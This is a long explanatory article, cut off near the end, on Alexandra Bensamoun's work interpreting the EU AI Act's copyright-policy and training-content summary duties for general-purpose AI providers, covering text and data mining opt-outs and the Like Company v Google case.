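# Alexandra Bensamoun on the EU AI Act's copyright and transparency duties for general-purpose AI models

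## Who is Alexandra Bensamoun, and what does the AI Act require on copyright?

Alexandra Bensamoun is a French law professor who specialises in copyright and artificial intelligence (AI) law. She teaches at Université Paris-Saclay and has advised the French Ministry of Culture on what AI companies owe to rights holders (the authors, performers, producers and publishers whose works they use). Much of that advice concerns the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which dates from June 2024. Article 53 of the Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, such as large language models. These companies must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Bensamoun campaigned for this transparency while the Act was being negotiated, then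 chaired the French task force that interpreted it. She now backs a further measure in French law, which would presume that an AI company has used a protected work once there is plausible evidence that it did.

### Career and public roles

Bensamoun is a professor of private law and criminal sciences at Université Paris-Saclay. Her thesis dealt with the dialogue between legislators and judges in copyright law as technology changed, according to the university's profile of her, *Alexandra Bensamoun* (2025). She became a lecturer at the university in 2007, ran its research centre for intellectual property law from 2013 to 2016, left for a chair at Rennes and returned in 2021. With Grégoire Loiseau she wrote *Droit de l'intelligence artificielle* (2019), an early French survey of AI law.

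She advises the French culture minister as a member of the CSPLA, the High Council for Literary and Artistic Property, where she sits as a "qualified person", or expert. The University of Geneva's *Alexandra Bensamoun (distanciel)* lists several missions she led for the council, on subjects such as the liability of technical intermediaries. The most relevant here are covered in two reports from 2020, one in January on the legal and economic challenges of AI in the cultural sectors and one in December on the copyright exceptions for text and data mining. AI developers in Europe now rely on those exceptions, which she had studied about two years before ChatGPT appeared.

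In September 2023 the French government named Bensamoun to a commission of fifteen experts to draft a national AI strategy. The commission delivered its report to President Macron on 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament voted for the AI Act. A week later Bensamoun described the work to a committee of deputies, in a hearing transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2024). She had represented culture and the media on the commission. Four of its twenty-five recommendations concerned those sectors, and the first of these was to implement the AI Act's transparency duties.

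She spoke more freely at a Paris city hall hearing that June. In the record, Ville de Paris' *L'IA et la propriété intellectuelle* (2024), she recalls being the only lawyer among the commission's fifteen members and describes it as much more of an economic and industrial committee, run by the economy ministry. She also told the councillors that she had promoted transparency at European level, working with members of the European Parliament. Her readings of Article 53 therefore draw on close knowledge of how the text came about, but she also wanted that text and helped obtain it.

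### The 2024 and 2025 reports

On 12 April 2024 the chairman of the CSPLA, Olivier Japiot, sent Bensamoun a mission letter on behalf of the culture minister, Rachida Dati. Her tasks were to assess the scope of the AI Act's transparency duty and to list the information that rights holders in each cultural sector would need to exercise their rights. The resulting report, Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024), *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, was presented to the CSPLA on 9 December 2024. Lionel Ferreira, a member of the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, served as rapporteur, and Frédéric Pascal, a professor of applied mathematics, assisted.

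The task force had about seven months and a narrow brief. It proposed no changes to the law and left aside personal data, competition law and bias in training data. France also wanted it to produce a draft template for the summary to put forward in Brussels. Its list of contributors includes Google, Microsoft and the French model developer Mistral AI, but rights holders' organisations far outnumber AI developers.

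A notice at the front of the report makes its authors "solely liable for its content", and the report does not bind the CSPLA or the minister. Three people worked on it, so the task force's conclusions are not necessarily Bensamoun's personal opinions. Bensamoun and colleagues note that Thomas Courbe, a senior economy ministry official, told *Le Monde* in June 2024 that the government had given the CSPLA two copyright missions. The second covered payment for cultural content used by AI and had an economic part and a legal part. Bensamoun wrote the legal part with Julie Groffe-Charrier and presented it on 23 June 2025. The same caution applies to this second report. Its authors alone are responsible for it, and its proposals go beyond existing law.

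### The two copyright duties

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national implementing laws. Its duties on general-purpose AI models fall on the "provider". The Act's current text, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as a person or body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

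Article 53(1) contains four duties. Points (a) and (b) concern technical documentation, for the authorities and for companies that build the model into their own products. The other two concern copyright, and the European Commission's *Article 53* gives their current wording:

- Point (c) requires "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights". In particular, the provider must identify and respect the reservations by which rights holders withdraw their works from text and data mining, and must use "state-of-the-art technologies" to do so.
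- Point (d) requires a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The provider must make it public and must follow a template, the form issued by the AI Office.

The AI Office is the European Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.

The copyright policy is a set of internal measures, and nothing in point (c) obliges a provider to publish it. It must deal with EU copyright law as a whole, since the words "in particular" make the reservations one item among others. The training-content summary is a public document. Under recital 107 it should help people with legitimate interests, copyright holders among them, to exercise and enforce their rights, while taking account of trade secrets. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their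 own.)

Point (d) is worded more loosely than some of Bensamoun's descriptions of it. At the Ville de Paris hearing in June, she told councillors that models must now list the protected sources they have used, and that the duty concerns only copyright and related rights. Point (d) does not contain the word "list", and it covers "content", whether protected or not. By December, Bensamoun and colleagues had adopted the wider reading of what the summary covers. They reasoned that recital 107 refers to training data "including" copyrighted material, which would be a pointless clarification if the duty covered only that material. The main dispute over the template became how detailed the summary must be, and on that question their position was close to her June description.

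Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code written by independent experts and published in July 2025. A provider that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Following the code protects a provider less than following a harmonised European standard, because under Article 53(4) only a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance.

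### Open models and training outside Europe

Some developers release their models openly, letting anyone download the weights (the numerical values a model acquires in training) and use, change and redistribute the model. Article 53(2) exempts the providers of such models from the two documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to present what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and provide the training-content summary.

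The reason, given in recital 104, is that publishing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the data used to train it or how the developer complied with copyright law. A novelist can download all of an open model's weights and still be unable to tell from them whether her books were in the training set, so the openness that justifies lighter documentation elsewhere does not help her here.

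According to recital 106, any provider that places a model on the EU market should have a copyright policy "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. A company that did all its copying in California therefore still needs a policy that respects European reservations of rights. The stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining a competitive advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's. Recital 106 covers only the policy, but the summary requirement also applies to providers based outside the EU, because Article 2 applies the Act to providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market wherever they are based.

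The AI Act does not settle whether copying in California infringes European copyright. It leaves copyright enforcement to other laws (recital 108), and copyright is traditionally territorial. Bensamoun and colleagues concede in a footnote that the territorial reach of the copyright directives "remains a complex topic". A provider with no copyright policy could break the Act without infringing anyone's copyright, and a provider could also infringe copyright without breaking the Act.

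### The text and data mining exception and the opt-out

Training a model involves copying works, and copying normally requires the rights holder's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) makes two exceptions for text and data mining. It defines this broadly as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends or correlations.

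Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access, and rights holders cannot exclude them. Commercial AI developers rely on Article 4, which lets anyone mine works for any purpose if they have lawful access and the rights holders have not expressly reserved the use of those works "in an appropriate manner". This reservation is the opt-out. For works publicly available online, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate manner.

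If a newspaper puts its articles on a free website without reserving its rights, a copyright exception lets an AI company copy them for text and data mining without asking or paying. The company can do this with a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically. The exception does not cover articles copied from a pirated archive of the subscribers' edition, because the company would lack lawful access to them. If the newspaper adds a notice to its site, in a form that software can read, reserving its rights against text and data mining, the company needs its authorisation, which the newspaper may refuse or charge for. A university team doing scientific research can still mine the articles under Article 3.

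A user of a work must ordinarily seek permission first, but Article 4 leaves the work open to mining unless the rights holder opts out.

Bensamoun and colleagues sort the technical ways to opt out by what they attach to. Some attach to a place on the internet. The best known is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Signals of this kind cover an article on a newspaper's site, but not a copy that a reader has pasted into a forum. Other methods attach to the work itself, through an identifier or through data embedded in the file. An embedded signal can travel with a photograph unless someone strips it out. The task force found no single method suited to every kind of content, and it cited press reports of AI companies ignoring robots.txt.

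It is disputed whether Article 4 covers the training of generative AI at all, and Bensamoun has doubts too. But Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act explicitly refers to Article 4, so providers must plan as if it does.

The exception also helps explain how the transparency duty came into the Act. At the hearing in Ville de Paris, Bensamoun said that the cultural sector had obtained the duty by tying it to the 2019 directive. Nobody could apply the exception properly without transparency, so supporters of the duty could present it as not entirely new. The argument is persuasive, because a newspaper that has opted out can do little with its right if it cannot find out whether a developer copied its pages anyway.

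### When the duties apply

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied since 2 August 2025. Since then, a provider placing a new model on the EU market has needed a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training content. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Early application of the AI Act*, attributes the earlier date to recital 179 and to how quickly these models were developing and spreading.

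The Commission's powers to enforce the duties took effect twelve months after the duties themselves. Those powers are in a different chapter, which followed the Act's general date of application, and Article 113 also delayed the article on fines for these providers. During those twelve months the duties were binding, but the Commission could not fine a provider for ignoring them. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, has told its members that the AI Office's full powers of investigation and enforcement have applied since 2 August 2026.

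Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, under the third paragraph of *Article 111*, the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the amended text. A rights holder who looks in December 2026 for the summary of a model launched in early 2025 may therefore find none, without the provider being in breach.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the duties in Article 53, their 2025 starting date or the 2027 deadline for older models. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the full text.

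The Omnibus does change some of the provisions surrounding these duties. A rewritten Article 56(6) requires the Commission to assess whether codes of practice cover the duties in Article 53, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the board on which the member states sit, and to publish the result. The AI Office also gains wider powers, including on-site inspections, over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Those powers apply to the finished product, such as a chatbot, and not to the underlying model. The Commission already had exclusive power to supervise the models, as the Council of the European Union (2026) recalls in the recitals to the Omnibus. Under the same recitals, the AI Office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise to do the work within a reasonable time, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

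## How much must a provider disclose about its training data?

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. Bensamoun's task force wanted this summary to list everything providers had collected, down to dated web addresses, without revealing their processing methods. In July 2025 the Commission chose a much shorter form, in which providers name their largest datasets and the websites from which they scraped the most data.

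Bensamoun and colleagues had seen evidence that, without a list, providers responded to rights holders who suspected their works had been used by asking them to name the works and where the provider had supposedly obtained them. Few rights holders could know that. The task force also recognised that providers struggle to answer a constant flow of sometimes vague requests from millions of people.

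### One duty or two

Bensamoun and colleagues consider the copyright policy and the training-content summary inseparable, though they acknowledge that the Act seems to treat them as independent duties. They describe the policy as "the inverse of the detailed summary". If a provider's policy is to skip every site that has opted out, the list of sites it used shows indirectly whether it kept to that policy. They conclude that the summary should include the policy's main elements, such as whether the provider's crawlers obey robots.txt and how it checked datasets it bought or borrowed.

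Their best textual argument for a single duty is that the copyright policy and the training-data summary are the only two duties in Article 53(1) that also bind providers of open models. Their other arguments are weaker. They cite the aim of transparency in recital 107, but that recital concerns only the summary. They also read recital 108 as treating the two as a single obligation, although it refers to "those obligations". Bensamoun herself described the requirement for the cultural sector as twofold in a LexisNexis interview about the report. The single-duty argument is therefore better understood as a claim about purpose than as a claim that Article 53 contains only one rule. The practical conclusion is sound either way, because a publisher cannot use a summary to check whether its opt-out was respected without knowing which opt-out signals the provider recognises.

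### Ingredients and recipe

The phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" seems contradictory. Bensamoun and colleagues resolve this by judging sufficiency by the summary's purpose, which recital 107 says is to help enforce rights. They add that the EU's Court of Justice regularly insists that EU provisions must be effective. Rights holders cannot enforce their rights without knowing whether a provider used their works, so the summary must allow them to find out. It need not explain how the provider used the works.

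The report's central distinction is between the list of ingredients, which is public, and the recipe, which stays secret. The ingredients are the content a provider collected. The recipe covers filtering, which removes unwanted material, and tokenization, which splits text into the small units a model processes. The task force supports this distinction with recital 107, under which the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". On its reading, the summary must cover the ingredients completely, and the word "summary" only allows the provider to leave out the recipe.

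A list of this kind would include material that the provider collected and later filtered out. An author who found her novel on the list would know that the provider had copied the novel, but not that the model was trained on it, and the provider could try to prove that it wasn't. Knowing about the copying would still be useful to her, because copying alone requires permission or an exception.

The same recital poses a difficulty for this interpretation. Its example of an adequate summary is a list of the "main" data collections with a narrative explanation of the other sources, and it provides for a template that providers can complete in narrative form. A file of several billion web addresses is hard to describe as a narrative. The European Parliament also seems to have doubted that Article 53 already required a full list. According to a note by the law firm Nomos (2026), Parliament called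 in March 2026 for specific new provisions, including a duty to publish a detailed list of the protected works used.

### The providers' objections

Some providers told the task force that they should only have to name their main datasets, say whether they had used public data (without specifying which), give the type of data and explain the principles behind their processing. They relied on the word "main" in recital 107, on trade secrets and on recital 108.

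Bensamoun and colleagues reply that recital 107 mentions the main datasets only as an example. This is correct, as the words "for example" introduce them. But examples also indicate the level of detail legislators had in mind, so the reply shows that a longer list is possible, not that it is compulsory.

Recital 108 rules out a "work-by-work assessment" of training data, and some stakeholders inferred that the summary cannot list individual works. The task force answers convincingly that the recital limits what the AI Office must check, and that the Office can receive a long list without verifying every line. The task force also claims that the Office may examine individual works once someone complains. This has less support in the recital, which does not mention a second stage of review.

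Trade secrets are the most serious objection to disclosure, because recital 107 expressly protects them. Under the EU's 2016 directive, a trade secret is information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. The task force's strongest reply is that a company can hardly claim the contents of Common Crawl's public archive of web pages as its secret. Which parts of the archive the company kept after filtering may well be secret, but the French draft would not require companies to disclose that.

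The reply is weaker for pages that a company collects with its own crawler. The task force argues that a list of unfiltered addresses gives away no secret, but the directive's definition, which the report quotes, also covers information that is secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". The selection of addresses may therefore be secret even if each address is public, and a competitor could learn from it where the company looks for good data.

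The task force also relies on a data protection case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), about a customer who was denied a mobile phone contract after an automated assessment of their finances. In September 2024 Jean Richard de la Tour, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, concluded that trade secrets could not override a person's right to understand such a decision. Bensamoun and colleagues think the same reasoning could apply to rights holders. This is open to dispute, because an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court and the customer wanted an explanation of one decision, not public disclosure. In February 2025, after the report was published, the Court held that a company claiming trade secrets must submit the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. The case therefore supports confidential access to a provider's trade secrets,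 which the task force also wanted, better than it supports a public list of training data.

The task force was not persuaded that disclosure would be too burdensome in practice. It thought that companies able to build models with billions of parameters could also list billions of addresses, and that rights management organisations were increasingly able to search such lists.

### The French draft and the final template

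The draft template in the 2024 report sorts content by legal risk. Providers need to give only light detail on open content (works in the public domain or under a free licence). For everything else, they must give web addresses, harvest dates, the legal basis for collection and any available identifiers, such as a book's ISBN. If a dataset mixes the two kinds, or the provider cannot tell them apart, the stricter rules apply to the whole dataset, which gives companies a reason to sort their data early. *FR Report on the implementation of the EU Act published* (2024), from the picture industry association CEPIC, mentions a draft template that reached the rapporteurs during its hearing, so the task force had at least one model to work from.

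The European Commission published the final text, *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, on its website on 24 July 2025, described as a "common minimal baseline". The Commission had received over 430 responses to its initial consultation and comments from 111 stakeholders on its preliminary approach. A French Senate briefing describes bitter negotiations and intense lobbying over the template and the Code of Practice.

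| Item | French draft (December 2024) | Final template (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Open content | Datasets, harvesting method, all domain names harvested, size and type | No separate category |
| Other content scraped by the provider | Every web address, with its harvest date | The top 10% of domain names by size of content scraped, and the overall collection period |
| Public datasets compiled by others | List with dates, legal basis and identifiers, plus a link or list of contents | Name and link for large datasets, general description of the rest |
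| Private datasets from others, not licensed by rights holders | Same detail as for public datasets | Names only if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Licences | Whether agreements exist, and in which sector | Whether agreements exist, and for which type of content (text, image and so on) |
| Opt-outs | Method used to comply | Measures taken and opt-out protocols honoured |
| Legal basis for collection | Yes | No field |
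| Mixed datasets | Strictest category applies to the whole dataset | No such rule |
| Contact | A contact point for all inquiries and procedures | The provider's contact details |

The two forms are closest on opt-outs and licences. The final template has a section on the measures that providers take to respect opt-outs, as the task force wanted, even if the task force's single-duty theory did not prevail. Neither form requires providers to name their licensing partners. Bensamoun and colleagues accepted that companies treat their contracts as secret, but found it paradoxical that the same companies announce some of them in the press.

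The French draft and the European Commission are furthest apart on scraped content. Even for open content, the French draft asks for every domain name, which is more than the Commission requires for protected works. The Commission reasons that details of specific works would go beyond "just a 'summary'". Like the task force, it bases the level of detail on what people need to exercise their rights, but it puts weight on the word "summary", which the task force had refused to do. Providers may add web addresses in a box for additional comments.

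A provider must rank the domains it scraped by the amount of content it took from each and list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that it was unclear whether to rank text, images and other types of content separately or together, and how to measure size. The Commission classes Common Crawl as a publicly available dataset, so a provider that uses it must name it but doesn't have to list its domains.

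The European Federation of Journalists objected that the template covers only the top 10% of domains and lets companies avoid their obligations by invoking trade secrets. It is right about the domains, but its second complaint is harder to reconcile with the notice, where the Commission explains that it had already considered trade secrets when deciding what each field would require.

Both of Bensamoun's reports predate the final template, so neither assesses it. The report that the CSPLA (2025) published a month before the template already has a section on alternatives to transparency, including the presumption of use.

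### What a publisher would learn

Suppose a small magazine opts out through robots.txt in January 2026, and in March an AI company's crawler copies one of its articles anyway.

Under the providers' version, the magazine would learn that the company had trained on text from public websites, and perhaps the name of a large dataset. It could not tell whether the crawler had ever visited its site.

With the French draft, the magazine could search for its web address and find the article with a harvest date in March. It could compare that date with its opt-out and with the company's stated method for respecting opt-outs, then write to the contact point. It still could not show that the article remained in the dataset after filtering. If the company had taken the text from a forum where a reader had pasted it, a search for the magazine's domain would miss the copy.

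Under the final template, larger sites are more likely to be listed. If the crawler took content from two million domains, the provider must list the 200,000 that supplied the most. A site that supplied one article will almost certainly be missing, so its absence doesn't prove that it wasn't scraped. A national newspaper would probably find its domain on the list, but not which articles the provider took. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped an unlisted domain, but answering is voluntary.

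The magazine could do better if the article had reached the company through Common Crawl. The archive is public, so if the company identified the version it used, the magazine could search that version for the article. In this one case, the final template could come close to the list Bensamoun's task force wanted.

### What providers have published

Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that providers might use the year before enforcement to delay or minimise their disclosures, and several did. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* records that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 in November, each gave only a very brief description of its training data.

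Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz made the first systematic study of providers' public training-data summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). By January 2026 they had found four summaries and one similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each document on up to 242 points, grouped under transparency and usefulness. Apertus, an open Swiss model family, came first with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%.

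Small teams can evidently complete the form well. But the scores measure how fully and clearly a provider follows the template, not whether an author can find her book. Bria AI received an A for usefulness for a summary that describes training only on licensed data, and the template requires little disclosure about such data.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review from the Dublin group behind the study, mostly gave grades of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version, which removes the only way the magazine could have found its article. The lab's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, reached 80 summaries, with 46 models apparently still lacking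 one.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a good example of how a large provider completes the form. OpenAI dated it 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release in Europe. It names the crawler, GPTBot, and describes how GPTBot treats robots.txt, so publishers know which signal to use in future. However, in the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources", instead of domains. The summary gives a collection period of about March 2013 to May 2026, which is too long to compare with the date of an opt-out. It names Common Crawl without a version or link. On whether it has commercial licences from rights holders, OpenAI ticks "Other", a box it added to the yes and no options, and explains that it enters into broad partnerships.

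The missing domain names are hard to defend even on the Commission's narrower reading, since the template expressly requires a list. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered copyright compliance, among other subjects (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

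## How should providers respect copyright, and who should check?

In 2024 Bensamoun's task force worked on the basis that AI companies could rely on the text and data mining exception, and it concentrated on making opt-outs effective. Six months later she and Julie Groffe-Charrier doubted that the exception covered generative AI. An Advocate General of the Court of Justice has since concluded that it generally does, though the Court has yet to rule. The task force also expected the AI Office to investigate rights holders' complaints about providers. The AI Act supports this less well than the task force thought, because it expressly gives the right to complain about a model provider only to companies that build AI models into their own products.

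### Which opt-outs must a provider obey?

Bensamoun and colleagues wanted every provider to name the opt-out protocols that its crawlers recognise, including crawlers run by third parties. They saw no reason to accept only robots.txt.

It is less clear whether rights holders must use a signal that crawlers already understand or AI companies must build crawlers that can read whatever rights holders write. The task force admitted that obeying every signal in circulation could be an unreasonable burden, since there is no common vocabulary, but it thought providers should carry that burden. Recital 18 of the 2019 copyright directive counts a website's terms and conditions among machine-readable means, and rights holders cannot attach a signal to copies that other people post.

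The task force found some support in a Hamburg judgment of September 2024. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION, which compiles image datasets for AI training. The judges were inclined to treat a reservation written in ordinary language as machine-readable, but they decided the case in LAION's favour under a separate exception for scientific research. Kneschke lost again on appeal in December 2025, and the higher court did not accept that such a reservation was machine-readable in 2021, when LAION copied his photograph.

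The European Commission has been considering a central register of opt-outs, which would attach each opt-out to the work instead of the website. Finland and Estonia did the early technical thinking, and twelve member states joined a group to develop the idea, with France as an observer. In 2024 the task force reported rights holders' concerns about the register but left the question open.

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2025), in *Task force report on remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, were more sceptical. They feared that companies would treat a work's absence from the register as permission to use it. Rights holders would then have to register to keep their rights, and the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids such formalities. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier also asked who would pay for the register and who would be liable for its mistakes.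 More fundamentally, they objected that a licensing market should rest on opting in.

The Berne argument is strong against a compulsory register but weaker against a voluntary one that supplements other signals. A register could also help with a problem both reports describe, because a novelist could record her book once and the entry would cover copies on sites she does not control. If even a voluntary register is unacceptable, the remaining solution is to require permission in every case, which means changing or setting aside the exception.

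### Does the exception cover generative AI?

The 2024 report already mentioned doubts about the exception. Some rights holders argued that it was meant for extracting the semantic content of works (roughly, what they are about), whereas AI models also exploit the works' syntax, or how they are put together. Bensamoun and colleagues did not adopt this argument, and warned that settling it could take years of negotiation or litigation, which would hurt both rights holders and new companies.

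The directive's definition of mining also makes the argument difficult. It covers the search for patterns in text, and that seems to include patterns of word order as much as patterns of meaning.

The June 2025 report had a different tone because it was about payment, and an exception that allows free copying is an obstacle to a licensing market. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier pointed out that legislators had added the general exception by amendment without foreseeing its effects. They added that cultural organisations showed little interest even when France incorporated it into national law, and cited Bensamoun's own 2020 report as evidence.

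Their evidence on piracy is more damaging to AI companies. A large technology company reportedly trained a model on a pirate library containing more than 7.5 million books and 81 million scientific articles. The exception requires lawful access, so in their view an illegal copy at the start could "contaminate" everything that follows. This is a good reason to deny the exception to a company that used such a library, but not to one that copied only free websites and obeyed their opt-outs.

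They also questioned whether collecting web pages counts as mining. The exception covers copying for analysis, but an organisation that gathers pages for others may never analyse them. They repeated the 2024 report's criticisms of opt-outs and asked whether the law should suspend a rule that cannot work in practice. Legislators would have to decide this, since a court cannot normally disregard an exception just because companies breach its conditions.

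Their most ambitious argument relies on the three-step test, a filter that applies to every copyright exception in EU law. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. They thought that AI training would probably fail all three conditions:

- **Special case:** the copying is massive and sprawling.
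- **Normal exploitation:** free copying competes with a potential market for licences.
- **Legitimate interests:** models absorb works at several stages and can then imitate an artist's style, perhaps infringing the artist's moral rights as well.

The second condition matters most. A company needs a licence for mining only if the exception does not apply, so lost licence fees alone cannot show that the exception is invalid. The argument against the exception is stronger where companies already pay for similar content. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier drew a parallel with *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a US case in which the judge considered harm to potential markets. In September 2026 an appeals court also ruled against Ross, but it distinguished Ross's legal search tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The case is therefore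 a less useful guide to chatbots. Under the third condition, imitating a style is weak evidence of prejudice on its own, because copyright does not generally protect style.

Other lawyers are divided. The paper *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* also finds generative uses incompatible with the three-step test. The legal scholar Martin Senftleben has warned against using the test as a "backdoor" to disable the exception. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) disputes his view. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, doubts that training itself reproduces works, and argues that even if it does, the exception would authorise it where there is no valid opt-out.

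The best evidence that the text and data mining exception covers AI training is the AI Act itself, which refers to the directive's opt-out in Article 53(1)(c) and describes text and data mining in recital 105 as a technique for developing general-purpose AI models. If training always needed permission, requiring providers to look for opt-outs would have little point. Legislators also wrote these provisions after the release of ChatGPT, so they cannot have overlooked generative AI as their predecessors did in 2019. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier concede that the Act appears to confirm that the exception applies to training, but the Act does not exempt the exception from the three-step test.

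### Like Company v Google

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier expected the Court of Justice to clarify the law soon in case C-250/25. The Hungarian website operator Like Company had sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, and a Hungarian court referred questions about the model's training and its answers. The Court heard the case in its Grand Chamber on 10 March 2026, according to Google's lawyers, Hengeler Mueller. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had urged caution because the facts were "murky".

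In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training, according to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. Like Company was also relying on the press publishers' right, which covers only the online use of publications, and he did not consider training to be an online use.

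In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) answers the hypothetical questions anyway, for completeness, but cautions that some of his views on them are provisional. In his view, the exception generally allows AI companies to train large language models on protected works. He agrees with Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier that training involves reproducing works, but he finds that the three-step test does not change his reading of the exception.

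Szpunar's analysis of chatbot answers is more favourable to publishers. Gemini can retrieve web pages in real time to answer a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier had argued that the exception could not cover this, because the chatbot uses the pages to answer instead of analysing them to build a model. Szpunar asks whether the chatbot got around a paywall or similar barrier, and whether its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, though anyone remains free to repeat the facts.

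Like Company's example will probably not meet that standard. Its article reported a singer's wish to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Gemini's summary added a special pool, with measurements, that the article did not mention. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Szpunar did not think the summary infringed the publisher's right, but he rejected Google's argument that publishers of free articles implicitly consent to this use.

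The opinion has critics outside copyright law. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions the opinion makes about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, and he says no competition authority has found that they can. The 2025 report offers some evidence for his criticism. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier saw many letters from rights holders offering to negotiate with AI providers, and most had gone unanswered.

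A judgment should follow in about six months, according to AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026). The Court usually follows its Advocates General. If it does so here, it may not rule on training. Bensamoun's doubts about the exception would then still be legally arguable, but harder to defend. Providers would keep relying on the exception, so rights holders would depend heavily on its two conditions, lawful access and respect for opt-outs.

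### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns those conditions into practical commitments. The code was in its third draft when Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier finished their report. It seemed to them to favour AI companies, which were still threatening not to sign it. Rights holders' organisations objected so strongly that they would have preferred to remove the disputed copyright provisions. Spain's culture minister asked the Commission to revise the draft, and France was seeking a balance between the two sides.

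Under the final copyright chapter, published in July 2025, signatories commit to:

- write a copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and apply it;
- crawl only content that is lawfully accessible, without circumventing paywalls, and avoid sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers;
- obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable protocols, if standards bodies have adopted them or rights holders use them widely;
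- take proportionate technical measures to prevent infringing outputs, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms;
- give rights holders a contact point and deal with their substantiated complaints.

The chapter only encourages signatories to publish a summary of their policy. It meets the 2024 task force's demand that robots.txt should not be the only accepted signal, but it does not follow the task force's view that crawlers should adapt to whatever rights holders write. For example, a photographer who reserves her rights in a sentence at the foot of her website could not count on a signatory's crawler to obey it.

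Datasets that signatories obtain from others are a larger gap. The commitments on lawful access and opt-outs cover only crawling by the signatory or on its behalf, so they do not apply to a company that downloads a ready-made collection of pirated books, although copyright law still does. The third draft included a measure on content that signatories had not crawled themselves, but the final version dropped it, so on this point the code moved further from what Bensamoun wanted after she had criticised it.

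A broad coalition of rights holders' organisations complained at the end of July 2025 that the final code did not address their core concerns. Some AI companies thought it went too far. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to comply with Article 53, but neither accepted the code's complaints procedure for rights holders.

### Can rights holders complain to the AI Office?

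Bensamoun and colleagues describe two stages of supervision. The AI Office would start with a formal check that the provider had a copyright policy and had completed its summary. If someone then complained, the Office would examine the substance and could require the provider to prove that it had not used the content in question.

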